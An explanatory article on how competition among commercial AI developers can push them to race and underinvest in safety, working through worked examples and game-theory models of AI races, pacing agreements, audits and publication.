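# Competition among commercial AI developers: why profit and the collective good can diverge, and what might align them

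## When a developer's interest and everyone's interest come apart

A few companies build the world's most capable AI models, and they compete for customers, investors' money and technical leadership. Several of the people who run these companies, or "labs", warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Economists, executives and campaigners disagree about whether competition makes the labs move faster and spend less on safety than would be best for society as a whole. They also disagree about what governments, courts or the labs could do about it.

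Two of the executives took up the question in January 2026 at the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so" (Wright, 2026, *Hassabis on the future of AI*). He added that he had long hoped developers would work together scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks.

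On a separate panel, Hassabis sat beside Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei thought such systems might be one or two years away, Hassabis five to ten, and Amodei said he hoped for the longer timeline. When the moderator suggested that everyone should hope for more time, one of the two replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theory paper that opens with the Davos remarks, attributes this line to Amodei, as did Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* that week. The transcript from the World Economic Forum, which runs the meeting, attributes it to Hassabis, as does the one in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026).

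Amodei said that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach with "geopolitical adversaries", chiefly China. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out."

Both speakers had a stake. Anthropic was raising money at the time, and limits on chip sales would hold back its Chinese competitors. An executive who promises to slow down if everyone else does also gives up nothing until the others slow down. The remarks are decent evidence that two leading developers would prefer a general slowdown to the present race, but weaker evidence of what either company would do if a rival stopped.

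### The companies and their money

*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the four top American developers. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also build large models. Google can pay for DeepMind's research with money from its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise money from customers and investors.

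*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by usage. In the same six months it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. It has also promised cloud providers at least $475 billion for computing in the years ahead, and it owes much of that regardless of its sales, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The company told prospective shareholders, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Investors bought about $81 billion of its stock in November.

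OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions, usage fees and, since early 2026, advertising. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion in October, about $20 billion below earlier reports, according to Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Growth then reportedly stalled after its latest model was poorly received (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Citing the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, Landymore reported a $13.5 billion operating loss in the latest quarter and trouble closing a $20 billion funding round (2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

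Falling behind quickly hurts a developer with bills of this size, and talking about slowing down may hurt it too. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of the other three companies agreed within a day, and AI stocks fell that week. Martin concludes that even if the companies sincerely want to slow down, the market's reaction gives them a strong incentive to do the opposite.

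### Three standards

Economists compare companies' choices with those of an imagined planner, who in this case would choose the pace and safety of AI development for the good of everyone affected. A company pursuing its own profit can depart from the planner's choices in more than one way.

One reason a developer's interest can differ from everyone's is that its actions have externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on others and so do not enter the developer's calculation. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, patients are harmed, but that harm does not appear in the developer's accounts. Externalities can also be beneficial. If a model helps chemists find a drug, the people it cures gain far more than the developer collects in fees.

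Another source is business stealing, in which one firm's gain is only a loss to its rivals, as when it wins a customer from them by arriving first. The winning firm counts the full sale as a gain, but the planner counts none of it because the customer would have had much the same product from another firm. In practice, gains made at rivals' expense are mixed with gains that are not. Anthropic more than tripled its annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number* that it was overtaking a larger rival at the time, so they look at Anthropic and OpenAI together. The two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. That increase cannot be a transfer between them, though some of it may have come at the expense of other firms.

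The last concept is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes the choices stable, but an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

With these ideas in hand it is possible to separate three standards that people in this debate often run together:

- What is best for one firm depends on that firm's profit alone, including whatever it takes from rivals.
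- What is best for all the firms jointly depends on their total profit. Business stealing cancels out, since one firm's gain is another's loss.
- What is best for society depends on the firms' profits plus the gains and losses of customers and bystanders. This is the planner's standard.

A pace that suits every developer can still be wrong for society. Developers who agreed to slow down might use the agreement to keep prices high, or might settle on a level of risk acceptable to their shareholders but not to the public. Fudenberg and Koh's paper counts only the firms' payoffs, so its results concern the first two standards and not the third. Company law can make these standards slightly less distinct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*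 (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

### Two labs and a prize of 100

An example with made-up numbers shows how a developer's interest can differ from everyone's. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which stands for all the profit the technology will bring. Each lab chooses to be careful or fast. A catastrophe would destroy the prize for both, and "survival" means no catastrophe happens.

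If both labs are careful, survival is 98% likely and each lab has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.98 × 50 = 49. If one lab goes fast while the other stays careful, the chance of survival falls to 85%, but the fast lab wins 80% of the time. The fast lab expects 0.85 × 80 = 68, and the careful lab expects 0.85 × 20 = 17. If both go fast, the chance of survival falls to 75% and each again has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.75 × 50 = 37.5.

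| Lab A | Lab B | Survival | A expects | B expects | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 98% | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Fast | Careful | 85% | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Careful | Fast | 85% | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Fast | Fast | 75% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A expects 49 from being careful and 68 from going fast. If B goes fast, A expects 17 from being careful and 37.5 from going fast. Going fast is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same figures, so the only equilibrium is for both to go fast. Each then gets 37.5, when both could have had 49 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint.

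A's 19-point gain from going fast while B is careful combines two effects. A's chance of winning rises by 30 percentage points, which is worth 25.5 points at 85% survival, and B loses the same 25.5. The extra danger reduces each developer's payoff by 6.5 points. B therefore loses 32 points in total, and the two together lose 13. B's loss of 25.5 is business stealing and its loss of 6.5 is an externality, and neither gives A any reason to hold back.

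A bears some of the danger itself, but only a large risk would deter it from speed. If its rival is careful, speed gives A a higher expected profit as long as 80 times the chance of survival is more than 49, which requires a chance of survival above about 61%. A lab that cared only about its own expected profit would therefore let the risk of catastrophe rise from 2% to nearly 39% to get ahead.

Now suppose that speed is more dangerous. The chance of survival falls to 55% with one fast lab and to 35% with two, and everything else stays the same. A lab that goes fast against a careful rival now expects 0.55 × 80 = 44, less than the 49 it gets from staying careful. If the rival is fast, a careful lab expects 11 and a fast one 17.5. Each lab now prefers to be careful if and only if the other is, which makes this a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and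 one where both are fast.

Which outcome occurs depends on what the labs expect of each other. With these numbers, a lab does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. Disagreement about the danger can also prevent the good outcome. If the people who run Lab B believe the milder figures from the first game, they will go fast whatever Lab A does. Lab A's best reply is then to go fast too, even though it considers the resulting race disastrous.

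Fudenberg and Koh find the same switch in a fuller model, in which two firms decide when to stop advancing. At low risk each firm presses on regardless of its rival, and at high risk they face a coordination game, in which each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. Transformer and Martin both describe the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The Davos remarks are consistent with either game, because in both the labs prefer joint care to a joint race and would say so if asked. Anthropic's prospectus is also consistent with either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading, takes it to mean that the company will not pace itself alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would speed up once its rival had really slowed down, so an agreement needs penalties to hold. In a coordination game it would stay slow too, and the labs chiefly need good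 reason to believe each other.

### Adding everyone else

So far the example has counted only the labs' own gains and losses. Suppose a catastrophe would also cause outsiders a loss of 1,000. In the first game, two careful labs expect a combined profit of 98 and impose an expected loss of 20 on outsiders (2% of 1,000), so the total for society is 78. With one fast lab the total is 85 − 150 = −65, and with two it is 75 − 250 = −175. Two fast labs still expect a combined profit of 75, even though society would be better off if neither had entered the business.

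An agreement between the labs can end the race and still leave a gap between their interest and society's. Suppose both labs are careful and could remove the last 2% of risk at a cost of 5, without changing either one's chance of winning. The expected value of the prize would rise from 98 to 100, a gain of 1 to each lab. Their joint gain of 2 is less than the cost, so the measure would not be worth it to them even if they merged into a single company. Society would gain the same 2 plus the 20 that outsiders no longer expect to lose. That total of 22 is more than four times the cost, and the measure would still be worthwhile for society if the outsiders' loss in a disaster were anything above 150.

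The result depends on what else outsiders stand to gain or lose. The example gives them no benefit from the technology, but real customers and patients would get some. Suppose one fast lab is enough to bring the technology sooner, and outsiders benefit from the earlier arrival if no catastrophe happens. If that benefit exceeds about 168, the planner in the first game would want one lab to go fast, but not both, because a second fast lab adds danger without making the technology arrive any sooner. Whether competition makes development too fast for society is therefore partly an empirical question of how much danger speed adds and how much good it does.

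The positions in the dispute can be read as claims about these numbers. People who fear the race think that the fastest lab wins the prize and that safety suffers as a result. Others answer that customers and investors shun unsafe products, which gives the careful lab an advantage, and some developers say that a cautious company in the lead can get the others to follow its example. Supporters of liability would make developers pay the outsiders' 1,000, and supporters of binding rules would remove the fast option for every lab at once. Advocates of public or joint development would rather end the contest for the prize. Opponents of a joint slowdown reply that the benefits lost to the public would outweigh the harm avoided, or that a rival outside the agreement would win the prize.

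## The case that competition makes developers move too fast

A developer that does extra testing can lose customers, and much of the harm from a poorly tested model falls on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives both as reasons to expect companies to do too little about safety. The strength of this pressure is harder to determine, and economists and others have built formal models to study it.

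These models grew out of economists' work on patent races, which began around 1980. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research and the first to succeed gets the reward. Competition does not always make such research too fast. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes a market in which the amount of research does not depend on the number of firms and is smaller than society would want. Models of AI races add a danger that all the competitors share.

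### Skill, precautions and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers extend. The paper first appeared as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it cannot change and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions don't affect the danger.

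A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity, a number between 0 and 1. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. This can apply to companies that do not hate each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model for firms, links low enmity to a weak first-mover advantage, because if coming second still pays well, a firm would much rather lose the race than see it end in disaster.

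The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able, and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team taking no precautions ties with the strongest possible team taking every precaution.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

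- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so it gains ε × es/μ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. That costs it ε × 1/n.

The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More enmity raises the risk because it makes winning more valuable. More teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

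Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if this exceeds 1. A weak team takes few precautions because it seldom wins, so it loses little by cutting them. The risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ to overtake the leader, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader takes precautions only up to that level. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), which gives a disaster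 risk of 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is no larger than e.

Suppose two teams compete, with e = 1 and μ = 1. If they know nothing, each chooses s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 2), or 67%. If both capabilities are public, the average gap between them is 1/3 and the risk is again 67%. The paper's formulas give the following risks for other cases with μ = 1.

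| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams are safer when they don't know how their skills compare, because differences in skill usually settle the race and a small cut in precautions rarely changes who wins. When two teams can see that they are almost level, they know a small cut could decide the race, so each undercuts the other on safety in a race to the bottom.

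Some of these patterns have exceptions. Public information is safer than private information in two rows of the table, but if μ rises to 2 with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 33% with private. Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

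The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption in a model of two states racing for a military technology, where luck can give victory to the weaker side. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety sharply. On balance, public information is safer unless even a small lead largely determines who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a weak argument against making labs disclose how capable their models are. Their results on enmity look more robust, since a bigger reward for winning raises the risk whatever the teams know.

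### Putting time into the race

This model does not include time, so teams can choose how careful to be but cannot learn more about safety by waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, addresses the question of speed.

Gan studies a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A lab chooses only its research share, which is the fraction of compute that goes to capability research. In the main scenario, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and finish the takeoff period in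 18 months.

A lab that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute finishes in 22 months instead of 18. The delay is that short partly because the pace of research depends on the square root of the compute used for it, so halving that compute slows research by only about 30%. Each lab's total compute also doubles every six months, however the lab divides it.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard from then on. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe (for Gan, a loss of control over AI), given that it has not happened yet. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The hazard comes from having a capable model in use, which adds danger every month, and from training a stronger model, which adds danger with each step forward in capability, however long the step takes.

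Labs that go slower know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to models they cannot fully control. Gan combines the two effects into the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard accumulated over the takeoff period. At the racing speed it is 0.083, enough to lower a 75% chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. The value of a month falls as labs slow down, because the extra knowledge leaves less hazard to remove.

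### The racing hurdle

A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month is valuable enough. Gan calls the minimum value the racing hurdle and derives it from what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month earlier.

Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which the accumulated hazard would rise if all N labs finished a month earlier. Each lab accounts for one Nth of the hazard, so if only one lab finishes a month earlier, the hazard rises by V/N. A catastrophe would destroy everything that lab stands to earn, so the extra hazard reduces its expected payoff by a fraction V/N.

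In return, the lab gains in two ways. It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. It is also more likely to win a commercial prize that only one lab can win. In Gan's contest, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. When all N labs are level, a small head start raises a lab's chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N² per month.

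The value of the better odds depends on the size of the prize. Gan writes π for the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to earn. Each lab expects to earn 1/N of that total, so the prize is worth Nπ times a single lab's expected payoff. The better odds therefore raise that payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)/N² × Nπ, or κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains:

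V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. With this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three.

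The paper's alternative is a binding common rule that sets one research share for all the labs, at the level that maximizes their total payoff. The labs then all finish together, so none gains on another. Under this rule, the full added hazard, V, counts against a gain of only r, so a delay is acceptable if it is worth at least 0.25% a month. Racing labs reject any delay worth less than 33 times that.

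Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the common rule includes it too. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab ignores the danger to its two rivals. The remaining 7.5 points come from business stealing.

### How much slower a common rule would go

These hurdles translate into very different speeds and risks.

| Setting | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
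|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs racing, head start worth half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

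The common rule is close to a halt. Labs still finish in 69 months because their compute keeps doubling. By then each lab has nearly 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, so even 0.06% of it is more than the lab's entire original stock. If compute grew more slowly, the wait would be much longer. A government worried about foreign rivals might also refuse to wait 69 months. The best rule that delays the finish by no more than a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

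Gan also asks how much of the gap between a 75% and a 6% chance of catastrophe comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each lab's disregard for the danger to others. If a lottery awards the prize, speed no longer helps to win it, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab instead had to count all the danger its own research creates, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. Each cause's share depends on which is removed first because the two multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if all its gains from speed, including those in the contest, were three times as large.

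The contest explains less of the gap when the assumed danger is lower. Gan refitted the model so that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and the common rule carries about 4%. In this version, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-risk version and 44% in the low-risk one, so the headline figure of 91% overstates how strongly the model supports the contest as the explanation.

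### More labs

In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. The hurdle is 5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger. These figures assume that the number of labs does not affect the total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the overall chance of catastrophe still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

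Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a trade-off that Gan leaves out. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so a firm that hurries has less to spend on making its system safe. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

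They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it left the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AGI brings the winner 100 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs every firm 100. If two firms race on equal terms, each expects 0.5 × 40 − 60 = −40. A firm that drops out while the other continues expects −60, so it stays in. If neither built AGI, both would get zero, and a firm that built it alone would expect 40 − 60 = −20. The firms are therefore in a coordination game, where each does best by making the same choice as the other. *Strategic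 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the winner gets nearly all the reward and firms rush to deploy systems that they expect to lose money on.

The critical market size also matters for policy. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms the risk falls, because some of the extra money goes to safety, and with many it rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a concentrated industry.

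Polborn's earlier model, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about how the number of rivals affects risk. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, and the most reckless developer alone determines the chance of catastrophe. A single developer would be the safest and two rivals the most dangerous. Adding more rivals reduces the recklessness, because a slightly more powerful product is then less likely to change who wins.

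Under Polborn's formula, two rivals are more reckless than three only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. Someone who would die in the catastrophe probably meets that condition. A company that looks only at its own value may not, since losing the race could leave it worth almost as little as a catastrophe would. If it doesn't, a third rival makes the race more reckless.

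The models' results thus differ on whether five labs are more dangerous than three, but they more consistently suggest that several labs are more dangerous than one.

### Restraint, publication and audits

Gan tests what happens if one of three labs slows to the 0.06% research share that the common rule would set. Its two rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. A milder cut by one lab, to 5%, achieves 28% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

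When one lab slows down, its rivals may not. In Gan's model, their response to a small cut in one lab's pace depends on the size of the prize compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. The main scenario is exactly at that threshold, so a small cut by one lab has no effect on the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, competitors slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to caution, and all the firms can end up better off. Both papers assume the commitment is credible, which is a strong assumption for a company that needs to raise money. If all the labs only promised to adopt the common rule's pace, each would gain by breaking the promise.

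Full publication does much better in Gan's model. If every lab immediately published every finding about capabilities, all the labs would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so a lab would give the two exactly the same relative weight as the common rule. The labs would slow to the common rule's pace without being forced.

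Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it is a different kind of information from that in Gan's. Their teams learn how far rivals have got, and knowing that a competitor is close gives them a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, teams receive their rivals' discoveries and can use them. Once a team has all of a competitor's results, there is no longer a lead worth hurrying for.

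Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan points out that labs release work after a delay, that they keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. The model also covers only the danger of losing control, so it leaves out criminals who would use published methods.

Safety audits, such as those six companies promised in a White House accord in September 2026, leave the incentive to race in place. Gan models stricter auditing by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4%.

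More productive safety research also leads labs to speed up. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once the labs speed up. Audits and better research still reduce the risk considerably in these calculations. The model does not cover whether auditors would get companies to spend five times as much on safety.

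### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026, rather than estimating them from data. The forecasting group, which wants the government to slow AI development, offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The figure that determines how quickly safety knowledge grows is also highly uncertain. The group guessed that strict risk limits could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%, and Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause, which Gan's paper acknowledges is an assumption.

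The racing speed is an input too. Gan assumed that labs would put half their compute into research, then worked out how strongly the market must reward a head start for them to choose that share. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the value of a month at the assumed speed, and κ = 0.075 was set to make the equation balance, without using market data. As the table shows, if a head start were worth half as much, three racing labs would face a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The assumed research share matters less. Refitting the model to a share of 25% or 75% changes the racing risk to 66% or 79%, and removing the contest first still closes about 90% of the gap.

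This method also attributes to the contest any haste that the model does not otherwise explain. The labs in the model race despite knowing that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the prize has to be very attractive. A lab whose leaders put the chance at 5% might move just as fast with no rivals. Gan finds that when the chance is below about 12%, discounting and disregard for others' losses are enough to push labs past the assumed speed without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan reasons that the chance should be higher if takeoff is as fast as the model assumes.

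Delay helps only if people learn about safety in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, half of the learning continues even without dedicated compute. If time brought no new safety knowledge, going slower would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by building it has a reason to reject the conclusion even if they accept all of the game theory.

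The common rule is also best only for the labs jointly, not for society, because it leaves out customers and bystanders. These omissions bias the rule in opposite directions. Customers would lose from a late arrival, though during the wait the labs would have far more compute to serve them with existing models. Bystanders would gain from a safer arrival.

A rough calculation shows how impatient society would have to be for the racing speed to be right. Suppose a planner would lose the technology's entire value in a catastrophe, and loses a fixed percentage of it for each month of delay. The planner slows down until the benefit of another month's delay equals that percentage. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, the racing speed is right only for a planner who loses 8.3% a month. A year's delay would then destroy about 63% of the technology's value, which is hard to believe even of a very beneficial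 technology.

At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing speed is right if each month of delay destroys 1.7% of the value, or almost a fifth over a year. At a 5% chance, the figure is 0.31% a month, or a little under 4% a year, which is close to an ordinary discount rate. A planner who also counted the lives lost in a catastrophe would go slower in every case. Still, whether the labs are going too fast depends much more on the size of the danger, and on whether time reduces it, than on the details of the contest.

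Gan also fixes how much compute labs put into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model and they would otherwise move all of that compute into safety. The model therefore cannot show labs cutting safety to save money, which many critics fear most. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single lab, lets safety compute vary and counts what customers lose. In the paper's model, moving compute from customers to safety, most of it early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, without delaying any advance in capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. However, a regulator makes that choice in the paper, and a lab that wants to keep its paying customers might not make the same one.

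Finally, the competitors in these models commit in advance. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that competitors decide only once in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model, each lab picks a single research share for the whole takeoff period. A real lab could slow down for a month, see whether its rivals followed, and speed up again if they did not. Gan acknowledges that such strategies could change how fast the labs go.

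## The case that profit can hold developers back

People who expect the market to restrain AI companies point out that a developer loses customers if its products misbehave, and loses its future profits if it causes a catastrophe. Their argument doesn't require executives to care about humanity or governments to agree on anything. It also gets stronger as the industry grows, because companies that expect larger profits have more to lose.

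The example of two labs competing for a prize of 100 included the first loss, yet a lab would still have let the risk of catastrophe reach nearly 39% to get ahead of a careful rival. But those labs chose only once. When companies choose repeatedly, each has another reason for caution if it knows its competitor will respond by speeding up too.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other in this way. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and society's preparations, rises by g units a year. The firms cannot affect g, which lies between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed gains capability faster than the threshold rises.

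There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of disaster, which may rise with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because models already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Progress at full speed raises the firm's profit at a rate of α a year, and the same progress by its rival lowers the firm's profit at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

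A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g, the same speed as safety. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is so far behind that the wait isn't worth it. A firm that has fallen behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides when to slow down to let it catch up.

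### When pacing pays

The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is the same, λ a year, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on it. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) with no danger, and each firm is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at the full rate of α − β, but the hazard reduces their value in the same way as extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]. Pacing is at least as good for both when

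λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the yearly danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the yearly growth it gives up. If α − β is 0.10 a year and g is 0.5, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace, so pacing together is better for both if the hazard is above 5% a year.

This shared benefit is not enough to make pacing an equilibrium. If one firm kept pacing whatever the other did, the other could take business from it by racing alone, and would gain from doing so unless the hazard exceeded the higher threshold of (1 − g)α. The table shows each firm's value, in years of current profit, for α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%.

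| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Racing alone while the rival keeps pacing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | 33.3 | Racing only |
| 8% a year | 10 | 7.7 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
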